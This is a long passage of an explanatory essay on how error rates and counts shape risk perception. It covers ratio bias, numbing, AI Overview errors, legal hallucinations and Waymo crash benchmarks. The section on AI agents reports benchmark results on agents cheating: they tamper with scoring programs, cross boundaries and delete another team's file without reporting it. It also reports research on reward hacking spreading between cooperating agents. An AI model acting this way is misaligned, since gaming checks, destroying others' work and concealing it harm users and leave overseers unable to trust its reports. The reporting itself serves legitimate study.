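In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) offered people $1 each time they drew a red jelly bean from a bowl. Participants could draw from a small bowl with 1 red bean in 10, or from a large one with more red beans but worse odds, such as 7 in 100. Many chose the large bowl. They said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. The effect was weaker when a red bean meant losing $1.

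Psychologists call this preference **ratio bias** and attribute it to **denominator neglect**, the habit of attending to the number of red beans and giving too little weight to the total. Denes-Raj and Epstein explained the bias with a theory that people have two ways of thinking. The rational one can work out the odds, but the experiential one responds more to something concrete, like a handful of red beans, than to a ratio.

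Later researchers doubted how strong the effect was. Someone who chooses 9 in 100 over 1 in 10 gives up only a cent on average, so participants had little reason to think hard. Some would pick the wrong bowl through carelessness, and if the large bowl is never the better choice in an experiment, all of those mistakes add to the measured bias.

In *Innumeracy and incentives*, Dale, Rudski and colleagues (2007) therefore made the large bowl the better choice in about half of the rounds. More than 160 students each made 300 choices. They made more errors when the small bowl was better, so the bias was real, but much of what earlier studies had measured was probably noise. Paying students 5 or 10 cents for each win improved their choices overall but did not reduce the bias.

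In earlier studies, participants had often chosen in front of an experimenter, who sometimes told them to follow their gut feeling. Lefebvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009), in *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon*, instead let 166 students in Rotterdam choose anonymously, and far fewer chose the worse bowl. In a second experiment, with 78 students in Lyon, they also randomised the order of the choices and paid every student for one of them, with prizes of up to €120. Mistakes were then about equally common in both directions.

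| Experiment | Chose the large bowl when it was worse | Chose the small bowl when it was worse |
|---|---|---|
| Denes-Raj and Epstein (9 in 100 against 1 in 10) | 54% and 61% in two experiments | Not tested |
| Dale and colleagues | 41% | 24.5% |
| Lefebvre and colleagues, Rotterdam (9 in 100 against 1 in 10) | 23% | Not tested |
| Lefebvre and colleagues, Lyon | 7.2% | 9.6% |

Lefebvre and colleagues concluded that the bias's relevance to policy was "doubtful at best". They also ran a test in which each student saw only one version of the risk, which is closer to how people encounter risks in the news, and again found no bias. But only about 26 of the 78 students saw each of the three versions, too few to rule out a modest effect.

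The question is still open. *Ratio Bias Across Cultures and Disciplines* (2025) describes the research as inconsistent and attributes this to six shortcomings in earlier studies. To try to avoid them, the researchers ran the same experiment with students in several countries. The Lyon result may be too reassuring about newspaper readers, since nobody pays them to judge an error rate correctly and few will stop to work it out. It is better evidence about people who have time to compare the figures and something to lose by getting them wrong.

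### Death rates and time periods

Ratio bias also appears when people rate risks instead of betting on them. In *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%*, Yamagishi (1997) told participants how many people out of either 100 or 10,000 die from each of 11 well-known causes. They rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first. Results for the other ten causes were similar, and the pattern appeared again in a second experiment. The wording may have exaggerated the effect, because 24.14 people is hard to picture.

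The writers on AI Overviews disagreed about which time period to use. Bonner and Newell (2008) tested the effect of that choice in *How to make a risk seem riskier*. They asked 48 Australian students to rate 11 causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25. Each student saw deaths per day in one session and deaths per year in another, a week apart. For cancer, the figures were 100 a day and 36,500 a year.

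The yearly figures received a higher average rating than the daily ones, 14.53 against 13.23, although "every day" might have made the danger feel closer. Bonner and Newell suggest that people anchor on the number of deaths and then adjust too little for the period. However, 18 of the 48 students gave higher ratings to the daily figures, and the average rating was only about a tenth higher for yearly numbers that were 365 times as large.

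Bonner and Newell also describe a study by Pinto-Prades and colleagues, in which the effect was much larger. Participants would accept a medical treatment with up to a 37.1% chance of death when they saw the risk expressed as deaths per 100 patients, but only up to 17.6% when they saw it as deaths per 1,000.

If people judge AI errors in the same way, "225 billion a year" should alarm them somewhat more than "26 million an hour".

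### Numbing by large numbers

A large total can also leave people unmoved. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) ran three experiments on what they call **psychophysical numbing**. They expected a rescue to seem less valuable when more people were in danger, much as a candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room but hardly any in a bright one.

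In the first experiment, 54 students played government officials choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students weighed each of these against spending on transport or jobs, not against each other, and rated the small-camp programme more highly. When the researchers asked outright, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp.

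In the second, 162 students decided whether to send a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive. They chose to send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

In the third experiment, 165 students said how many lives a new treatment must save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. About 65% required a treatment to save more lives if the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. When the same students then ranked three treatments with the figures side by side, only about 16% still ranked them by the share of patients saved, and most preferred the treatment that saved the most lives.

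Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also describe a study in which Summers and others asked people to judge the size of death tolls from wars. The answers fitted a power function:

perceived size = k × (number of deaths)^β

Here k is a constant that depends on the scale, and β measures sensitivity. If β is 1, twice as many deaths seem twice as bad. For deaths per war, β was 0.32, so a death toll ten times as large seemed only about twice as large. When participants saw the same deaths as a daily figure, β rose to 0.99 and the numbing almost disappeared.

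If people responded to AI errors as they did to deaths per war, TechSpot's figure of 57 million wrong answers an hour would seem only about twice as bad as the cautious estimate of 7 million. Most readers would then care little about the dispute over how many searches show an Overview, even though the answer changes the count by a factor of eight.

Researchers disagree about the cause of numbing. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) attributes it to a general tendency to value each additional unit of gain or loss less than the one before. An article from the British Academy proposes that people compare a death toll with others they have seen. Most deadly events kill few people, so small tolls are familiar and differences between them stand out, while differences between very large tolls do not. If the article is right, few readers could judge the scale of 51 million wrong answers an hour, because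 they rarely see similar figures.

### How a count can both alarm and numb

Ratio bias and numbing seem to conflict, because Yamagishi's participants gave too little weight to the size of the population and Fetherstonhaugh's gave it too much. The results probably differ because the studies asked different questions. Yamagishi asked how dangerous something was, which draws attention to the number of deaths. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked what help was worth, and helping half of a small camp feels more like solving the problem than helping 2% of a large one.

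A headline count in the millions may alarm readers more than a percentage would, but still leave them unable to grasp the difference between one million and 50 million. A company or regulator that quotes only counts might therefore get the public's attention without helping people distinguish a bad system from a much worse one.

Numbing could also make improvements look pointless. Suppose a change to a search feature prevents a million wrong answers a day. That would halve the errors in a product with 2 million a day but remove less than 0.1% of them in a product with 1.2 billion, even though just as many people may benefit.

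### Natural frequencies

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many mistakes about risk come from the way experts present numbers, and that people reason better with **natural frequencies**. These are counts of the people or cases in one stated group and in each of its parts.

The earlier table for an imaginary detector of psychosis or mania used natural frequencies. It started from a million users, which made it easy to see that only 693 of 1,692 flags were correct. Few readers could work out that share from the detector's percentages alone.

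Gigerenzer also objects to relative risks given without a baseline. A 100% increase could mean a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, or from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10. In October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that some newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, and abortions in the UK rose by almost 9% the following year.

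*Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* used a survey experiment to measure how much the wording of a risk can affect decisions. Without any information about breast cancer, 66.8% of respondents recommended taking a treatment. The share was 21.2% among those who read that the treatment doubled the risk of breast cancer, and 49.0% among those who read that it raised the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Part of the gap between these two groups is sensible, because the group given the counts had learned that the risk was small.

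The same problem arises when an AI company publishes only a relative change, as OpenAI did when it reported a 65% reduction in replies that fell short.

Gigerenzer's argument supports a statement such as "9 wrong answers in every 100", but not "tens of millions an hour" without the total number of answers. Yamagishi's results show that natural frequencies can also mislead if the group size changes, so a writer comparing two systems should use the same group size for both, such as errors per 1,000 answers.

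### Experts and regulators

The way a risk is expressed can affect the judgement of even trained and experienced people. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of an American association for psychiatry and law, and 409 replied. The clinicians read summaries of real patients and judged how likely each was to harm someone after leaving hospital. They judged a patient to be much more dangerous when the researchers gave the risk as a frequency than when they gave a comparable probability.

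Clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital when told that "20 out of 100 patients" like this one would be violent than when told that the patient was "20% likely" to be violent. Slovic and colleagues think the frequency makes clinicians picture violent people, while the percentage stays abstract.

Clinicians also gave lower probabilities when the answer form had more options at the low end of the scale. Instruction in estimating probabilities did not remove this effect.

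*Communicating violence risk* (Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2002) then tested the explanation about images in a survey of 226 clinical psychologists. If the explanation was correct, a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious. Frequencies and vivid descriptions both made psychologists more cautious, but only those who worked in forensic facilities, where patients are involved with the courts. The effect of wording on experts therefore seems to depend on where they work and what they have seen there.

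Doctors can misread percentages in their own specialty. In a survey of 150 gynaecologists, 31% thought that a 25% reduction in deaths from breast cancer meant that screening would save 25 or 250 women in every 1,000, when the true figure is about one.

These experts were clinicians, and regulators work differently, which could make their judgement better or worse. An official who compares several systems in one table has the side-by-side view that reduced numbing in Fetherstonhaugh's third experiment. An official who reads about one system at a time, perhaps after a frightening incident, is closer to the clinician with a single case file. Regulators could reduce the risk of misjudgement by requiring every company to report in the same units and by reviewing the reports together.

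### An experiment on AI errors

None of these experiments concerned AI, and people may react differently to a machine's mistakes. Psychologists call the tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person, after seeing both make the same error, **algorithm aversion**. If this tendency applies to AI Overviews, the headline "millions wrong every hour" could damage Google more than a similar headline would damage an encyclopaedia publisher.

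An experiment could separate the two effects. Every participant would read a short article about a service that answers 100 million questions a day and gets 9% of them wrong. A random half would see a headline stating that 91 in every 100 answers are correct, and the rest would see one stating that 9 million a day are wrong. The article itself would contain both figures, so that only the emphasis differed. Independently, half of the participants would read that AI writes the answers and half that trained staff do.

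Participants would then say whether they would use the service, whether they would check its answers, and whether a regulator should suspend it. They would also estimate how many of the next 100 answers they got from it would be wrong, which would show whether the headline had changed their understanding or only their feelings. Another version, with an error rate of 1% and a count of 1 million, would test for numbing. If people who saw the count reacted almost as strongly to 1 million errors as to 9 million, while people who saw the rate distinguished clearly between 1% and 9%, the count would be the worse guide to risk.

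The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. Suppose switching from one headline to the other raised support for suspending the service from 40% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 390 people for each headline, or 780 in all. Testing whether the headline's effect is ten percentage points larger for AI than for human staff would take about four times as many people, a little over 3,000.

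### A combined format

A publisher can avoid relying on one frame by giving the rate, the count, the exposure and a comparison together. For AI Overviews, the figures might look like this.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 9 wrong in every 100 | Oumi's test on difficult questions, February 2026 |
| Exposure | About 1.9 billion Overviews a day | 5 trillion searches a year, with an Overview on 13.7% |
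| Count | About 170 million wrong answers a day | Rate multiplied by exposure |
| For one user | About 1 wrong answer a week | Someone who reads ten Overviews a week |
| Earlier version | 15 wrong in every 100, or about 280 million a day | Oumi's test in October 2025, at the same exposure |
| Ordinary search results | Unknown | Oumi did not test them |

A news article could give the same information in three sentences: "On difficult test questions, 9 in every 100 AI Overviews were wrong in February, down from 15 in October. If everyday answers are wrong as often, about 170 million of the 1.9 billion Overviews Google shows each day are wrong. The test did not measure how people would have done with ordinary search results."

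The count also needs a range, which would run up to about 1.2 billion a day if every search produced an Overview.

Earlier research found that graphs make people avoid risks more than numbers do. *Foreground:background salience*, by Stone, Sieck and colleagues, tests whether this happens because the graphs highlight the people harmed. If so, a chart that shows nine harmed people in red should also show the 91 who were unharmed.

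A headline has no room for all of this, but it can include both a rate and a count, as Search Engine Land's did. The comparison with ordinary search is harder to supply because researchers would have to give the same questions to people who see only the ordinary links and record how often they get a wrong answer.

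## Which errors people and systems act on

Most of the wrong answers in a headline count do no harm, because nobody acts on them. A wrong answer causes harm only if the system shows it to someone, that person reads and believes it, it bears on a decision, and nobody catches the mistake in time. The expected-harm formula combines every step after the first into a single term, the share of errors acted on.

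### An invented example

Suppose a search feature shows 1 million wrong answers. All the percentages here are invented.

| Step | Share that passes | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|
| The feature shows the answer | | 1,000,000 |
| Someone reads it | 40% | 400,000 |
| The reader believes it | 50% | 200,000 |
| It bears on a decision | 5% | 10,000 |
| Nobody catches it in time | 80% | 8,000 |

People act on 0.8% of the errors. This figure is a product of shares, so a factor-of-two mistake in any one share changes the result by the same factor. The most uncertain step is therefore the one with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values. The ranges below are also invented, but they illustrate the problem.

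| Step | Possible range | Errors acted on, if the other shares stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads it | 20% to 80% | 4,000 to 16,000 |
| The reader believes it | 25% to 75% | 4,000 to 12,000 |
| It bears on a decision | 0.5% to 20% | 800 to 32,000 |
| Nobody catches it in time | 50% to 95% | 5,000 to 9,500 |

The share that bears on a decision has the widest range because it depends heavily on the subject, as in the earlier comparison of dates and drug doses. People would act on 125 errors if all four shares were at the low end and 114,000 if all were at the high end.

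The steps also affect one another. People may check an answer more carefully when a decision depends on it, so an analyst who takes the average for each step from a different study could overestimate the harm. The example also leaves out readers who don't act on a false answer themselves but repeat it to someone who does.

### Whether people read past an AI Overview

The best evidence on what people do after seeing a Google AI Overview comes from a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. Google looked the same as usual for 396 people, chosen at random. The extension removed every Overview for another 374 and moved the other results up. The remaining 295 went to Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of them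 dropped out or bypassed it that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

The first two groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42% triggered an Overview. That is three times the share that Xu and colleagues found for trending queries. The participants were all desktop users, but they were searching for their own purposes, so 42% is probably the better guide to ordinary use. Using it would raise the estimate of wrong answers from 7 million an hour to about 22 million.

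| Searches that triggered an Overview | Overview visible | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

Overviews cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without a click by 33%. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen give revised figures of 39.8% and 34.5%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that did not trigger an Overview, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference.

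The whole effect on clicks came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. Because Google decides the position, the difference between top and lower Overviews could also be due to the kinds of question that get a lower one.

Readers who visit a website may discover that the Overview is wrong. With an Overview shown, about 18 more of every 100 searches ended without a click than when it was removed. But more than half ended without a click even when the Overview was removed. Someone who doesn't click may have believed the Overview, ignored it, or found what they needed in the short extracts under the ordinary links. The experiment therefore shows that Overviews make people less likely to check by visiting websites, but it does not show how many people believe the Overviews.

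Few readers use the links inside the Overview. Those links accounted for about 8% of clicks in the experiment. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* reports browsing data from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in which people clicked a source in the summary about 1% of the time. If so few people open the sources, few will notice when one contradicts the Overview.

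### Whether people notice a wrong answer

Xu and colleagues mention a controlled experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and support for policies. So people take in what the summaries say. But an accurate summary can also change minds, and the result does not show how often readers spot a false one.

Studies of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, come closer to showing which errors people act on. In a common design, participants make a judgement, receive wrong advice, and can then change their minds. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, explains why the judgement comes first. If someone gives up a correct answer after seeing wrong advice, the advice very likely caused the change.

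*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar method to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified aircraft using a guide, and some then saw AI advice that contradicted them. One group switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, so the same kind of advice can mislead one population more than twice as often as another.

Both figures are far below the 50% in the invented example, but the participants had already formed a view and had a guide to check it against. People who type a question into Google often have neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

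Patients are probably easier to mislead than the participants in the aircraft study. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of self-diagnosis with AI, cites earlier research in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept incorrect advice from clinical AI systems. It also cites evidence that wrong answers can mislead medically trained people who know AI well. The study focuses on patients who already suspect the wrong illness and ask a chatbot that agrees with them.

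Surveys can estimate how many people act on a chatbot's health advice without asking a professional, but that number includes people who acted on good advice. Someone who drank more water and someone who stopped taking a heart medicine would both answer yes. Suppose 10 million people acted on the advice without asking a professional, and 5% of all the chatbot's health advice was wrong. That would suggest 500,000 people acted on an error, but the true number would be lower if people tend to call a doctor when the advice sounds odd. It would be more useful to ask people what the advice was and have a clinician judge it.

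### Invented citations in court

Courts keep a rare public record of AI errors that people acted on. In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting legal decisions about material that AI made up, mostly citations of cases that do not exist. His database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

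Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. An accusation from the other side is not enough, although he makes an exception for some decisions where the use of AI remained unconfirmed. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

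In each of these cases, somebody trusted the invented material enough to submit it to a court, and the judge or an opponent caught it. The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, which are the ones most likely to have influenced a ruling. The errors it covers are also unusually easy to detect, since anyone can look up whether a case exists. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, warns that AI also produces arguments that subtly damage the client's case, which are harder to find.

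*AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor in Britain had cited a non-existent case in the High Court. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people have prepared with AI. The 2,334 cases would be about one in 430 if there were 1 million such filings, and about one in 43,000 if there were 100 million. That number is also changing quickly. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at American firms over the summer, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

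The error rate of legal research software does not measure how often lawyers file its errors in court. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools invented or misstated material in 17% to 33% of tests. The tests did not record whether a lawyer would have noticed the problem before filing.

Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but this does not show which users are most careless. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of 100 British entries to this group and 18% to lawyers and law firms. Lee warns that these shares do not establish comparative error rates, and some of the entries are only suspected cases. People without a lawyer may make more mistakes per filing, or they may use AI for more of their filings.

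Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, which is plausible. If the use of AI in legal work grew over the same months, the error rate fell faster than the count. The fourth-quarter count is incomplete, however, and cases that surface later could raise it.

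Charlotin told Robert that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered". Lee was gloomier about the smaller British collection. He had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but wrote that he "was proved wrong".

### Whether better accuracy leads to less checking

People who worry about automation bias argue that a more accurate system can be more dangerous, because its users stop checking. This could mean that each remaining error is more likely to get through or that more errors get through in total, and the two require different calculations.

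If p is the error rate and c is the share of errors that users catch, the number of uncaught errors per answer is p × (1 − c). The figures in this table are invented.

| | Error rate | Share of errors caught | Uncaught errors per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, average users | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| Older system, careful users | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| New system, trusting users | 2% | 5% | 19 |

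Users of the new system are much more likely to miss an error when they encounter one. Switching to it still cuts uncaught errors from 50 to 19 if the older system had average users, but nearly doubles them, from 10 to 19, if it had careful users.

If the error rate falls to a fifth of what it was, the total number of uncaught errors rises only if the share that users miss grows more than fivefold. That share can't exceed 100%, so users must have been catching more than 80% of errors before the improvement. An increase in the total is therefore most plausible among professionals who used to check almost everything, such as pharmacists or pilots.

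Uncaught errors per AI Overview seem unlikely to have risen when the error rate in Oumi's test fell from 15% to 9%. They could have risen only if users had been catching more than 40% of errors before the drop, and Agarwal and Sen found that only 28% of searches with an Overview led to a click on another website. Readers can also catch an error from their own knowledge or a second search, and they may click more often when an answer looks wrong, but a catch rate above 40% still looks doubtful.

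Experiments give the claim some support. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) summarises older work by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. It also cites reviews in which people who received wrong AI advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people who received no advice. Neither result shows what happens when an aid that people already use becomes more accurate.

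The effect may also be weaker at work than in the laboratory. A review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Experts can also rely on AI too little, as the physicians in the NOHARM experiment did when they left good AI advice out of their plans.

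A direct test would randomly assign people to versions of one system with different error rates, such as 10%, 5% and 1%, let them use it for several weeks, and count the errors they failed to catch. The 1% group would need far more answers than the 10% group, because its users would encounter errors much less often.

System design affects how much people check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to their own answer first. Explanations helped when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone, but otherwise they could make people trust the system more. An Overview's links can act as an explanation, but Oumi found that they failed to fully support more than half of the correct answers, so checking an Overview often means starting the search again.

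### AI agents

An AI agent can delete a file or send a payment by itself, so its mistakes may take effect before anyone reads them. In the invented example, removing the reading and believing steps would raise the number of errors acted on from 8,000 to 40,000. More than 5% of these would probably concern something important, because people use agents to get things done. With agents, it matters far more whether a person approves risky actions first and whether the system can undo them.

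The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on what Gray Swan calls ordinary tasks. Cheating here means reward hacking, which is taking a shortcut that appears to meet the goal without doing the job properly. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has published scores for 20 models.

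| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the scenarios, which take place in 11 simulated environments, with each version run five times. An agent might tamper with the program that scores its work or cross a boundary it was supposed to respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

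These percentages measure how often agents cheat in scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote to include an opportunity to cheat, not how often they cheat on everyday tasks. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a day and 1% of them offer such an opportunity. At Gray Swan's rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once every 12 days and Gemini 3.8 Flash about six times a day. Nobody has published the real share of tasks that offer an opportunity to cheat, so the tracker is more useful for choosing a model than for predicting the number of incidents.

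The test is also small. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the margin of error is 1.2% to 7.8%. Models a few points apart could easily swap ranks, but chance cannot explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The average gives every scenario equal weight, so fooling a scoring program counts as much as destroying a colleague's work. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

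When agents work together, one agent's cheating can spread to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

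These errors are correlated, so a cheating rate measured on agents working alone could be far too low for a team. Catching an error also protects less with agents than with human readers. A lawyer who learns that a citation is false will normally stop using it, but most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected". A company that runs teams of agents should therefore refuse the work and also remove the cheat from the shared record.

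Reports from users give a rough idea of how serious agents' mistakes are outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public posts about agents that misbehaved and uses a language model to sort them by type and severity. Of 3,607 incidents, the model classed 40.7% as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% (121 incidents) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The project has not verified the reports and, like Charlotin's database, has no denominator. People are also more likely to post about a deleted database than a misnamed file, so severe errors probably make up less than 3.4% of all agent errors.

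### What companies could measure

Google could learn much more about this chain than outsiders can. It could take a graded random sample of real Overviews and compare what people did after right and wrong answers to similar questions. Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to record scrolling, clicks and the position of each Overview, and Google could record the same data on its own pages. If people searched again or opened a website more often after a wrong answer, some of them were probably catching the error.

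To learn what people believed or decided, which browsing records don't show, Google would have to ask a random sample of users a few days later what they had done with the answer, and tell them if it was wrong. To measure a share of about 5% to within one percentage point, it would need replies from roughly 1,800 people who had believed a wrong answer. With a 9% error rate and the invented shares for reading and believing, Google would have to sample about 100,000 Overviews to find that many people. If only one in ten users replied, it would need a million, still a tiny part of one day's Overviews.

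Chatbot companies could run the same survey, starting with health, legal and financial questions. Anthropic's search for distorted actions in Claude conversations missed people who never returned to say what they had done, and the survey would reach them.

For agents, the useful figures are the number of mistaken actions per 1,000 tasks, the share of those that a person approved in advance, the share that someone reversed before they did any damage, and the damage done by the rest. A count of reversals would leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, so the company would need to audit a random sample of the actions that nobody reversed.

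## Comparison with human error and with what people would otherwise use

Even an exact count of the errors people acted on would not show whether an AI system left them worse off, because people also make mistakes without it. The system's error rate needs a comparison, and there are three to choose from. The **human baseline** is the error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions, averaged over good and bad performers. A stricter comparison is with a careful expert, such as an attentive driver or an experienced specialist. The **counterfactual source** is whatever the user would have relied on without the AI system, which might be a professional, a website, a friend or a guess.

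A system can have a lower error rate than one alternative and a higher rate than another. Suppose a chatbot misjudges 10% of worrying symptoms, doctors misjudge 5%, and people left to themselves misjudge 30%. Whether the chatbot increases or reduces the number of errors depends on whether its users would otherwise have seen a doctor or relied on their own judgment.

| Users | Errors without the chatbot | Errors with it |
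|---|---|---|
| 600 who would have guessed | 180 | 60 |
| 400 who would have seen a doctor | 20 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 100 |

The chatbot halves the total number of errors but doubles it among people who would have seen a doctor.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo (2026) reported in June that its driverless cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had in the same areas. The comparison covered more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. Waymo has since extended the record to 271.3 million miles, through June.

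| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |

The benchmark starts from police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where Waymo operates. The company includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and excludes freeways. It then gives more weight to the human crash rate in the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. The benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco but 0.10 in Phoenix.

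Waymo must report even minor collisions to the federal government, while about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. The company therefore adjusts the human injury crash rate upward to account for this. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would show about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82% fewer. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

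The human and AI rates also need to count the same unit. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles, whereas Waymo counts only its own vehicle. The matching human figure is therefore the number of crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would overstate its cars' risk relative to human drivers by a factor of nearly 1.8.

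### From a rate to crashes avoided

Waymo converts the rate into a count of crashes avoided by multiplying the human benchmark rate by its own mileage and subtracting the crashes its cars had. Its percentages imply that over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes and Waymo's cars had three. In June, when its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was avoiding one serious crash every eight days.

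Three serious crashes are too few for a precise percentage. By chance alone, the fleet's true rate could be anywhere from 85% to 99% below the benchmark. Waymo also classes a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and marks the crash "unknown" if the company cannot get the report in time. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

Waymo (2026) had reported a 92% reduction in March, at 170 million miles. That figure and the later 94% and 95% all fit a total of three serious crashes. If that was the total each time, the apparent steady improvement came only from the added mileage.

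The count of crashes avoided is also right only if every Waymo mile replaced a mile of human driving. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or stayed at home. If only half of the miles replaced human driving, Waymo would have avoided about 26 serious crashes instead of 55, and about 330 injury crashes instead of 841. It would still reduce injury crashes overall as long as more than 18% of its miles replaced human driving.

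### Independent studies and their limits

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers for 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

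Waymo's rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though on a small sample. Across all four cities, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own figure of 82%. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind these figures, also reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

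IIHS is independent of Waymo, but its researchers had to judge from the companies' own descriptions which crashes a human driver would have reported. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to make a similar judgement. The model classed 26.8% of the crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, against 21.6% in the IIHS study. If the number of Waymo's driverless crashes counted as reportable rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 61% instead of 68%. The descriptions are also incomplete. The model classed 17.9% of crashes in which an airbag deployed as not reportable because the company's description did not mention the airbag.

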